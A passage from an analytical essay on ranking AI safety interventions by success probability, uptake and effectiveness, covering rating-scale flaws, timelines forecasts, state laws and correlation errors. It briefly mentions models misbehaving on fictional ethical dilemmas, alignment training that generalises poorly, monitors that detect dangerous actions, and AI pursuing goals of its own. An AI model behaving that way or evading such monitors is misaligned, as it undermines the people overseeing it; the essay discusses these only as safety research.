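Another problem is that agreement ratings don't measure how much risk an area would remove. An expert who is sure that an area would remove 5% of the risk, and considers that significant, will strongly agree with the importance statement, and so will an expert who expects it to remove 60%.

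The survey handles cost well for a funder with about $10 million to spend, because it gives every area the same budget. The institute acknowledges that this puts larger projects at a disadvantage. It lists important areas with low tractability separately, and suggests that work on securing AI infrastructure may need more money and more than two years.

### How narrow scales hide large differences

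The survey's top area scored only 4.6 times as much as the bottom one. Scores made by multiplying two ratings from 1 to 5 can differ by at most a factor of 25, so they could not show a hundredfold difference in value even if every expert knew about it.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) calls this range compression and gives an example with two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. A US military standard would rate the second as the greater risk, because each spill is more serious and both leaks are in the highest frequency class. But the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

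We can see the same effect by converting the components of the four interventions into ratings. Krisper lists two common ways to divide the range from 0% to 100% into five levels. Linear bands have upper limits of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, while logarithmic bands have upper limits of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%.

| Intervention | Linear ratings | Product of linear ratings | Logarithmic ratings | Sum of logarithmic ratings |
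|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 2 | 8 | 5, 5, 5 | 15 |
| B | 3, 3, 1 | 9 | 5, 5, 5 | 15 |
| C | 1, 1, 5 | 5 | 4, 4, 5 | 13 |
| D | 5, 5, 1 | 25 | 5, 5, 4 | 14 |

With linear bands, D comes first by a wide margin, because its effectiveness of 3% gets the same rating as B's 12%. A's success probability is 20%, the top of the lowest band, so raising it to 21% would double A's score to 16. If we numbered the linear levels from 0 to 4, all four interventions would score zero.

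Adding the logarithmic ratings works much better, giving the correct order apart from a tie between A and B. Adding is correct here because each level stands for a tenfold increase, as with the points 80,000 Hours uses.

Average ratings can also hide differences in the chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The averages for dangerous capabilities and false information were nearly the same, at 3.49 and 3.44, but the chance of catastrophe was 21.5% for the first and 12.8% for the second. Pragmatic mitigations cut the 21.5% to 12%, yet they lowered the average severity of each of the 24 risks by only about half a point or less. One reason averages hide these differences is that the steps between levels are very unequal. For physical harm, level 3 ("substantial") means 1 to 99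 casualties, and level 5 means more than a million deaths.

One remedy is to space the numbers further apart. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked 14 experts to rate the importance of AI security projects from 1 to 5. They then replaced the ratings with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the scoring guide. The negative value lets a harmful project score below zero. If ten experts all give a project a 4, its average is 4 on the original scale and 10 on the new one. If five give it a 3 and five give it a 5, its original average is still 4, but its new average is 50.5.

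This allows large differences, but the result depends mainly on how many experts give the top rating. If one of 14 experts switches from 4 to 5, the average rises by 6.4 points. The two projects rated most important, a national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies and the sharing of intelligence with those companies, were only 0.14 points apart.

Gekker and colleagues then divided importance by the effort required, and again by one plus the number of existing projects. The deterrence strategy ranked first for importance, with 46.89, but scored only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. A library of security resources scored 2.29, although its importance was 8.75. The deterrence strategy was five times as important, but its divisor was almost 70 times as large. The effort scores and the count of existing projects therefore matter more to this comparison than the experts' views on importance. Dividing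 by effort makes sense only if an effort score of 4 means twice as much work as a score of 2.

### Ranking the doubts in a safety case

Having true probabilities doesn't help much if the formula then treats them like ratings. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, propose a way to decide which doubts to investigate first. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Their method starts with doubts about the argument's logic and doubts that might require major changes. It scores the others like this:

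*score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) ÷ (w₃ × effort)*

Probability is the chance that the doubt turns out to be justified. Impact is how much confidence in the whole safety case would rise if somebody refuted the doubt, and effort is a subjective rating from 0 to 1. The example has two doubts about a plan to take an AI system offline if it enables a new kind of cyberattack:

| Doubt | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score with all weights at 1 |
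|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: the attack might go unnoticed for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| D2: staff might be under pressure to keep the system online | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

Barrett and colleagues warn that the weights significantly affect the outcome, because the impacts are about ten times smaller than the probabilities. They recommend testing different weights. In their example, no positive weights can reverse the order, because D1 has a higher probability, a higher impact and a lower effort than the other doubt. But a third doubt with a probability of 0.2, an impact of 0.2 and the same effort as D1 would score 0.67 with equal weights, well below D1. Raising the weight on impact to 10 would give it a score of 3.67, compared with 2.58 for D1.

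The weight on effort doesn't affect the ranking, because it divides every score by the same number. Barrett and colleagues wanted the weights to let a team with few resources give more importance to effort, but this weight can't do that.

The sum also allows compensation. A doubt with D1's probability and effort but no impact at all would score 1.25 and come ahead of D2. Multiplying probability by impact would fix this, but it would pair the chance of confirming a doubt with the benefit of refuting it. A better score would be:

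*(probability × value of confirming the doubt + (1 − probability) × value of refuting it) ÷ effort*

An irrelevant doubt then scores zero, and the team has to say what finding a real flaw would be worth.

### When ratings help, and how to convert them

Ratings are a reasonable way to shorten a long list. Asking 53 people for careful probabilities for 105 research areas would probably have produced even fewer answers. A funder can use the survey to set aside areas that rank low on both questions, then estimate probabilities for the rest. Barrett and colleagues likewise conclude that confidence figures for safety cases are more useful for comparisons and "what if" experiments than as absolute values.

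Ratings can also show where experts disagree. Those in the survey disagreed most about building verifiable and robust AI architectures. The tractability ratings for this intervention had a mean of 3.33 and a variance of almost 3, where the maximum on a five-point scale is about 4. The experts were therefore sharply split, and a funder would learn more by asking both camps for their reasons than by relying on the mean.

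If somebody intends to multiply the answers, the best approach is to attach a range to each level before anyone rates anything. For the four interventions, useful bands might have upper limits of 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%. Raters can then spread 100 points over the bands, as in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. Suppose an expert does this for B's effectiveness:

| Band | Typical value | Points | Contribution |
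|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3% | 2% | 25 | 0.5% |
| 3–10% | 6% | 40 | 2.4% |
| 10–30% | 20% | 30 | 6.0% |
| 30–100% | 60% | 5 | 3.0% |

The contributions add up to 11.9%, close to the 12% in the original table. The top band has only five points but supplies a quarter of the total, so the expert should think hardest about it.

Ratings already given without ranges are harder to convert into probabilities. A funder could ask some of the same experts for probabilities in a few areas rated high, middling and low, to see which probabilities match which ratings. For the survey, the funder would also need to ask about uptake.

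If each rater picks only one band per component, multiplying the lower limits together gives the lowest possible score, and multiplying the upper limits together gives the highest. The scores range from 0.003 to 0.09 for A, 0.009 to 0.3 for B, 0.0003 to 0.01 for C and 0.0009 to 0.03 for D. B is almost certainly better than C, but the bands are too wide to show whether A or B is better.

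## Finding numbers for success, uptake and effectiveness

The rating bands were too wide to show whether A, the new training method, or B, the evaluation standard, ranks higher. Narrower ranges need evidence, and some of the three components have much more of it than others. Public records show some of what developers have adopted, but hardly anyone has measured how much catastrophic risk a safeguard removes.

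### Success: similar projects and forecasts

A base rate is the share of similar past projects that succeeded. Suppose a funder finds 20 projects that tried to develop a new training method, and 3 of them met a threshold like A's. The raw rate is 15%. Because 20 is a small sample, statisticians often add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 4 ÷ 22, or about 18%. This correction assumes that all success rates were equally likely before seeing the data, and under that assumption there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between 7% and 33%. A's success probability of 0.2 fits this evidence well, but 0.1 would too.

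That range accounts only for chance. Failed projects are also hard to find because researchers rarely write them up. If another 20 projects failed and were never written up, the corrected rate would drop to 4 ÷ 42, or just under 10%.

The success rate also depends on what the funder counts as success. Interpretability researchers long hoped to explain neural networks completely. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team turned from that goal to safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text were working better and now support monitors the company uses. The work has so far failed to reach its original goal, but it succeeded if any useful result counts. A funder who counts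 any useful result when estimating the base rate, but assumes the effectiveness of a complete explanation, will overrate the next project of this kind.

Facts about the project can then raise or lower the estimate from the base rate. At 18%, the odds of success are 4 to 18. Suppose A's team has a promising pilot result, and such results are twice as common among projects that later succeed as among those that fail. The odds double to 8 to 18, a probability of 31%.

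Another option is to ask forecasters A's question directly. They should not all come from A's team, which may be as optimistic as the Department of Energy was about its coal programme. Outside experts can be badly calibrated too. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do.

### How a shorter deadline lowers the chance of success

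Success probability is the chance that research produces results in time to matter, so it depends on both how hard the research is and when dangerous systems arrive. Forecasts of that date changed sharply in late 2026.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that they all now expect this in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave a 50% chance of it happening before 2029.

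They fear that a company would use such a system to build its successors before anyone had made it safe. If they are right, A's method has to be ready before a developer trains the first such system. The deadline in A's earlier question, the end of 2028, would then be far too late.

We can include the deadline by considering each possible arrival year:

*chance of success in time = sum over years of (chance the system arrives that year × chance the work is ready before it does)*

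Suppose the four interventions have these chances of being ready. The last column repeats the original success probabilities.

| Intervention | System arrives in 2027 | Arrives in 2028 | Arrives in 2029 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a new training method | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| B: an evaluation standard | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| C: a formal safety guarantee | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| D: an incident-reporting routine | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

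The next table shows the resulting success probabilities multiplied by the original uptake and effectiveness. The middle row matches Kokotajlo's 50% chance before 2029, and the bottom row makes 2027 likely, as the November update does. The rest of each split is hypothetical.

| Chance of arrival in 2027, 2028, later | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 15%, 75% (sceptical) | 0.038 | 0.032 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
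| 20%, 30%, 50% (like August) | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% (like November) | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.019 |

A's success probability falls from about 0.16 in the sceptical row to 0.05 in the November row, and A drops from first place to third. D barely changes, because companies could set up the routine within months. Dickens makes the same point about the whole field, arguing that much current safety work is most useful if powerful AI is more than 15 years away.

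The main evidence for the November forecast is a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence before publication, so funders and other outsiders can't check the number that changed the forecasts most.

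The forecasters' own record is another reason to use wide ranges. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now infer. Kokotajlo's median date for a related milestone, the automation of coding, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change by August. The November update contains several methods, whose central dates range from February 2027 to mid-2028.

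Others disagree with the headline. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns against both plans that work only if it arrives then and plans that need more time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

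A funder can weight the rows instead of choosing one. With equal weights, A and B tie at 0.026. The weights should also allow for a deliberate slowdown, which the November forecast excludes.

Two simplifications probably make A look worse than it is. A method finished too late for the first dangerous system could still help with later ones. AI could also speed up A's research, which would bring its completion date forward along with the deadline. That speed-up is probably smaller than what METR measured, because METR relied on well-specified tests and alignment research has few of them.

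### Uptake: costs, benefits and staff

Uptake is easiest to estimate one developer at a time. Multiply each developer's share of the risk by its chance of adopting the result, then add up the products. Here is a hypothetical industry in which A's uptake comes to 0.8, as in the original table:

| Developer | Share of risk | Chance of adoption if A adds 5% to training cost | Chance if A delays each release by three months |
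|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.45 | 0 |
| Uptake | | 0.80 | 0.35 |

An alignment tax is the money, time or performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy. In the example, replacing a small tax with a three-month delay cuts A's score from 0.048 to 0.021, below the scores of both B and D. The tax is one of the few influences on uptake that researchers can measure before anyone adopts their method, so it is worth asking applicants about.

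A developer can also lose business by adopting a safety measure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. But a method that makes products more reliable can earn back its cost. A ranker who raises their estimate of A's uptake for this reason should also subtract the harm from speeding up AI.

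A third influence is whether someone inside the company pushes for the measure. The evidence is thin and mostly discouraging. Employees at Google DeepMind objected to military contracts, yet the company dropped its ban on military uses, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Staff support probably helps a cheap research method, which an engineering team can adopt on its own, more than it helps anything that reduces revenue. A funder can at least ask whether a named team at each developer has agreed to try the result.

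### What developers have adopted

The same index has the most useful recent data on adoption. The Future of Life Institute collected public evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026, and five of them also answered a questionnaire.

| Practice | Developers doing it, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework (a policy for managing severe risks) | 5 |
| Publishing a whistleblowing policy | 2 |
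| Running human uplift trials on the flagship model | 0 |

Human uplift trials are experiments that measure how much a model helps people carry out harmful tasks. They take more effort than publishing a policy, which fits the idea that effort reduces uptake. But being easy clearly isn't enough to ensure uptake, because a whistleblowing policy is easy to publish and only Anthropic and OpenAI had done so.

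These counts differ from uptake in two ways. They count each developer equally, but the five with frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) probably account for much more than five-ninths of the risk. They also measure whether a developer has published a framework, not whether it follows one. The index's reviewers found that nothing in xAI's framework connected its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. If B's developers published test results and then ignored them, a count of published results would show high uptake, but B would do almost nothing.

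Uptake can also fall over time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain dangers, in some cases because competitors might not pause. A 2024 ranking that scored those pledges at full uptake would have been wrong two years later.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say about themselves, and that it's hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. A sensible range therefore has a low end that counts only practices with outside evidence and a high end that also counts plausible claims.

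### What the state laws change

California, New York and Illinois now require some of these practices by law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From January 2028 |
| Incident reports to the state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

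Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California. The dates for Illinois come from Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring add that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, effectively every major developer. The strictest duties in Illinois apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small company with a very capable model could be exempt from them.

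The laws change the uptake of frameworks less than one might expect. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice. The law makes the frameworks more consistent and harder to abandon, but it has not made publication universal. Five months after SB 53 took effect, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework, though some of them may fall outside the law's definitions.

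Independent audits are different, because almost no developer had arranged a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Suppose the laws raise the uptake of frameworks from 0.80 to 0.95 and the uptake of audits from 0.05 to 0.85. Illinois would then add 0.80 to the uptake of audits, while all three states together would add only 0.15 to the uptake of frameworks. But the audits don't start until 2028, and the November row of the deadline table gives a 60% chance that the dangerous system arrives before then.

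Legal uptake is also weak evidence of effectiveness. SB 53 makes it illegal to issue materially false or misleading statements about following one's own framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so a company with a weak framework can comply by following it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. The audits in Illinois will fill part of this gap by checking whether developers comply with the law, which is narrower than checking whether their models are safe.

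*Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policies. This is a separate pathway, and its value depends on whether there is time to pass those policies. New York has a quicker route because its law lets a new state office write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.

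Congress could still override these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that attempts so far had come from the executive branch rather than through legislation. One pending bill would bar new state obligations on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, although one of its sponsors now wants stronger state laws to survive. If there is a 0.2 chance that Congress cancels the audit duty, expected uptake is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.69.

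B and D need rescoring because of these laws. If a law required B's tests and raised their uptake from 0.5 to 0.8, B's score would rise to 0.058, above A's original 0.048. D loses some of its value because companies already have to report the worst incidents to the state. A grant for D adds only what the law leaves out, such as reports of near misses and sharing between companies.

### Whether to pay for advocacy

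Someone has to persuade legislators and companies to act, and Dickens argues that funders neglect this work. The summary of his review, which Rethink Priorities prepared, cites "quick estimates" that funding for implementation is less than 10% of funding for safety research. Dickens also cites a count based on LinkedIn profiles, which found three times as many AI governance researchers as advocates. The views in the review are his own, and he says he has no background in policy.

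Neither figure shows that more advocacy would work. Dickens thinks AI companies mostly spend their own policy money opposing safety rules, so safety advocacy could be both neglected and outspent. He worries less than many people that advocacy will backfire, partly because his earlier research found that peaceful protests tend to increase public support, though this is indirect evidence about lobbying a legislature.

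Advocacy is worth most where uptake is low and the other components are reasonably high. Suppose a campaign could raise uptake by 0.2 for any one of the four, up to a maximum of 1:

| Intervention | Gain from the campaign |
|---|---|
| A | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.012 |
| B | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.0144 |
| C | 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.0095 |
| D | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.0027 |

B gains most, although A scores higher overall. The same budget probably wouldn't buy the same increase in each case, and C's increase would be the hardest to get.

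### Why market share is a poor substitute for share of risk

Every uptake figure needs each developer's share of the risk, which nobody publishes. It is tempting to use market share instead. Suppose the developers who adopt a measure serve 60% of users but carry only 20% of the risk. If the measure's effectiveness is 0.3, then:

*using share of users: 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of the risk removed*

*using share of risk: 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the risk removed*

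A company with a popular chatbot and good security may be less dangerous than a smaller one that lets criminals download its models. Market share also doesn't account for what happens before release. OpenAI disclosed that one model was in broad use inside the company before external testing finished. A dangerous model could do harm during such a period, even though it has no customers yet.

A ranker could ask several experts to divide 100 points of risk among the developers, and calculate uptake from each answer. The lowest and highest results, say 0.2 and 0.45, would give the range for uptake. Safety grades such as the Future of Life Institute's can't replace these estimates, because a careless company with weak models may add little to the total risk.

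### When only cautious developers adopt

Uneven adoption could even increase the total risk if safeguards slow only the cautious developers who use them. According to the 2026 argument mentioned earlier, a small lead for reckless developers would then grow, because more capable AI attracts more investment and helps build its successors.

Suppose there is a 75% chance that a cautious developer builds the first dangerous system, with an 8% risk of catastrophe if so. If a reckless developer gets there first, the risk is 16%:

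*0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 16% = 10%*

A safeguard that removes 30% of the cautious developers' risk lowers their 8% to 5.6% and the total to 8.2%. But if it also slows them down, the 75% chance falls as well. The benefit disappears if that chance falls to about 58%, because 0.58 × 5.6% + 0.42 × 16% is about 10%. A strong safeguard can therefore be worth having even if it reduces its adopters' lead considerably. If a safeguard removes only 3% of their risk, the benefit disappears once the chance falls from 75% to about 73%. Weak measures that cause long delays are therefore the most likely to increase total risk.

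The evidence for the argument's premises is mixed. Adoption is uneven, with the index's overall scores ranging from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.33 for Mistral on a scale where 4.0 is an A. METR's report also supports the idea that better AI speeds up further progress.

The premise that caution makes a company fall behind has much less support. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three highest safety scores and are also among the leaders in capabilities. We would expect the opposite if the premise were true, though this doesn't show that safety work never slows a company down, since rich companies can afford more of it. The weakened pause pledges suggest that cautious companies may instead drop a safeguard that slows them down before they lose their lead. The safeguard would then do less harm than the argument implies, but its uptake would also be lower than the ranker hoped.

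If a law imposed the strong safeguard on everyone and it worked equally well everywhere, the risk would fall to 7%, and nobody would gain by refusing it. So the argument is mainly a reason to combine research with enforcement, and to ask who will have to use any burdensome safeguard. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have endorsed the option of slowing down, but only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time. A pause on those terms happens only if enough rivals join, so its average uptake is not enough to score it.

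### Effectiveness: what controlled tests can measure

The most direct evidence about a safeguard is an experiment that compares outcomes with and without it. Suppose researchers run a human uplift trial in which three groups attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. The success rate is 10% without AI, 30% with an unprotected model and 14% with a protected one. The unprotected model adds 20 percentage points and the safeguard removes 16 of them, so the safeguard's effectiveness against this kind of misuse is 16/20, or 0.8.

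With 50 people in each group, the 95% range for those 16 points is about 0 to 32, so the safeguard might do nothing or might remove all of the help the model gives. Even evidence this weak is scarce, because no developer in the index had run such a trial on its flagship model.

A more serious difficulty is that a test covers only a few of the situations in which a model could do harm. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on cases that resembled the test also improved the test scores, but not the results of separate audits. Two training methods can therefore look equally good on one test and differ greatly in other situations.

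Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic in its December 2026 update, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings can both be true, since some training can generalize well even if most doesn't. But a funder shouldn't assume that a new method will generalize well.

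To allow for this, we can divide the risk by how closely each situation resembles the test. This hypothetical split gives A's original effectiveness of 0.30:

| Situations | Share of adopters' risk | Reduction if training carries over fairly well | Reduction if it carries over poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much like the test | 15% | 90% | 90% |
| Related to it | 35% | 40% | 10% |
| Very different | 50% | 5% | 0% |
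| Effectiveness | | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The test result is 90% in both columns, but with poor generalisation A's score falls to 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.027, below B's 0.036. A funder could therefore learn more from independent audits in unfamiliar situations than from a more precise version of the original test.

For monitoring tools, the range should also account for what happens after an alarm. One of the index's reviewers objected to relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". If a monitor detects 80% of dangerous actions and staff stop half of those in time, its effectiveness is 0.4.

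### What expert surveys can and can't supply

When experiments are missing, people ranking interventions usually turn to surveys. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 measures. The three that stood out were incident reporting with security information sharing, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of the experts agreed that each of these was effective in all four areas of risk the survey covered, and more than 40% included them in their preferred combinations.

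That 60% is a share of experts, so a ranker can't put it in the effectiveness column. Like the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's importance ratings, it doesn't measure how much risk would be left. But experts rated incident reporting so highly that D's effectiveness of 0.03 is worth checking. They may have assumed that governments would act on the reports, which D doesn't provide for.

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gives probabilities, and its two scenarios allow a rough calculation of how much risk the experts expected mitigation to remove:

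| Risk | Chance of catastrophe under business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |

These figures are the combined effects of everything companies and governments might sensibly do, so they already include uptake, and multiplying them by uptake would count it twice. They are most useful as a ceiling. If all pragmatic efforts together remove about 44% of the risk, A's 4.8% means a single research project achieves about a ninth as much as all of them. That is hard to believe, and a funder with similar figures for a real grant should look for the component that is too high.

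Saeri and colleagues did not ask which mitigations work, how easy each risk is to reduce, or what the measures would cost. They described the mitigation scenario only briefly, and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. The largest reductions were for risks that started high, perhaps because those risks are easier to reduce or perhaps only because they had more room to fall. Only 34 to 163 of the 272 experts rated each risk. So we can use the study to help set a baseline and a ceiling, but not to rank A against B.

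### Building effectiveness from the steps of a scenario

Murray and colleagues published a more detailed alternative in December 2025, a risk modeling method with six stages. Analysts describe a scenario, break it into quantities they can estimate, and work out the risk without AI. They then choose indicators such as benchmark scores, use them to estimate how much AI changes each quantity, and combine the results into an overall estimate, such as the chance that cyberattacks cause more than a certain amount of damage in a year.

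We can find a safeguard's effectiveness by running such a model with and without the safeguard, changing only the steps it affects. Suppose 60% of the expected damage from criminals using AI comes from models on a developer's own servers, and 40% from models that anyone can download. A filter on the servers halves the chance that an attacker gets usable help, so it removes half of the 60%, or 30% of the total. If a third of that 30% returns because blocked attackers switch to downloadable models, the filter removes only 20% of the total.

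An expert asked for one overall number might not consider switching. The model makes the assumption about switching explicit, and the ranker can vary the returning share from zero to two-thirds to get a range for effectiveness, which falls from 0.30 to 0.10 as the share rises.

Most of the numbers for these steps come from experts. Turning benchmark scores into changes in real attacks is especially uncertain, because an AI model can do well on set problems and still struggle against a defended network. The risk models also omit scenarios nobody thought of. They are therefore most useful for crimes that already have a long record, such as fraud and hacking. A ranking of AI safety interventions can use the same arithmetic, but its ranges have to stay much wider because there is no record of AI systems causing catastrophes by pursuing goals of their own.

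## Testing the ranking against uncertainty and correlation

Multiplying the midpoints of the ranges for success probability, uptake and effectiveness can give a badly wrong score if these components rise and fall together. Even a correctly calculated score can be too optimistic if the ranker chose the project because its score was high.

### When uptake and effectiveness are correlated

Suppose a safety measure already exists, so its success probability is 1, but nobody knows which version developers will end up with. Two outcomes are equally likely:

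| Version | Uptake | Effectiveness | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Strict | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.045 |

Multiplying the mean uptake by the mean effectiveness gives 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, or 12.5% of the risk removed. But the measure removes 4.5% of the risk whichever version wins, so this estimate is nearly three times the correct figure.

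The general rule is:

*mean of the product = product of the means + covariance*

The covariance is the average, across outcomes, of uptake's difference from its mean multiplied by effectiveness's difference from its mean. Here that product is −0.4 × 0.2 = −0.08 in both cases, so the covariance is −0.08. Adding it to the product of the means gives the mean of the product, 0.125 − 0.08 = 0.045. The mean of the product equals the product of the means only when the covariance is zero, meaning the components are uncorrelated.

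A positive correlation has the opposite effect. If uptake of 0.9 came with effectiveness of 0.45, and uptake of 0.1 with effectiveness of 0.05, the true mean would be 0.205, and multiplying the means would underestimate it. The two levels of success for A, the new training method, were an example of this.

This may seem to contradict the earlier rule that components can depend on each other as long as each is conditional on the ones before. The rule still holds, but it's harder to apply to uptake than to success. Success either happens or doesn't, so "uptake if the work succeeds" is a single number. Uptake can take many values, and effectiveness may be different at each of them. A ranker who wants one figure for effectiveness should weight it by uptake:

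*(0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.09*

Multiplying this by the mean uptake of 0.5 gives the correct 0.045.

A ranker can quickly check whether correlation could matter by multiplying the two components' standard deviations, which measure how far each component typically is from its mean. The covariance can't be larger than this product. In the table the standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.2, so the error of 0.08 is the largest possible. If the ranker knew the uptake to within a few percentage points, even a perfect correlation would hardly change the score.

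### Why strong measures may be adopted less

For voluntary measures the main reason is cost. A safeguard that blocks more dangerous requests usually blocks more harmless ones too.

If the people designing a measure can choose how strict to make it, they should choose the strictness that gives the highest product of uptake and effectiveness. Suppose uptake falls in a straight line between the two versions in the table, so that uptake = 1 − 2 × effectiveness. A moderate version with an effectiveness of 0.25 would then have an uptake of 0.5 and remove 12.5% of the risk. Its score would therefore be 0.125, but that score would be wrong for a gamble between a weak version and a strict one.

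For laws, it is less clear that strength reduces uptake. In *tlevin's Quick takes* (April 2024), tlevin argued that radical proposals can make AI safety advocates and their allies look unreasonable to busy policymakers. On this view, the most effective people in Washington look for small wins that are good in themselves and make the next request smaller. tlevin admitted to not knowing of much systematic evidence on either side.

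In the version of the discussion on *tlevin's shortform*, someone with long experience in Washington replied that Congress now passes few bills, and that those it does pass tend to be either transformative laws or huge packages it can't avoid passing. Another commenter had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings. None complained about radical ideas, but they did dislike visitors who didn't understand why a proposal was stuck. This is some evidence against a strong backlash to radical ideas, although the sample is informal and policymakers may be too polite to call an advocate's ideas radical. Some research also suggests a "radical flank effect", in which radical activists increase support for moderate demands, although other studies suggest the opposite.

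A ranker should therefore probably assume a negative correlation for costly voluntary safeguards, and try both signs for laws.

### Averaging logarithms

Rankers often use points to score products that span several orders of magnitude, as in the three-factor framework. These points are logarithms, so if rankers average them over their uncertainty, the result is too low.

A critic of the points system gives the example of a problem with a 10% chance of being worth 1 billion units of good and a 90% chance of being worth 1 million. The mean is about 101 million units, but averaging the base-10 logarithms gives 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.3, or about 2 million units. On a scale with two points for every tenfold increase, that is an error of 3.4 points, enough to reorder many lists of problems.

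Smaller errors of this kind are easy to make. If a problem is equally likely to deserve 3 points or 5, a ranker will naturally write down 4, although the mean of the underlying values corresponds to about 4.5.

The lognormal distribution, the usual model for such quantities, shows how large the gap can get. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. When the median is 1 and the natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the average logarithm is 0, which converts back to 1. The true mean is:

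*e^(2² ÷ 2) = e² ≈ 7.4*

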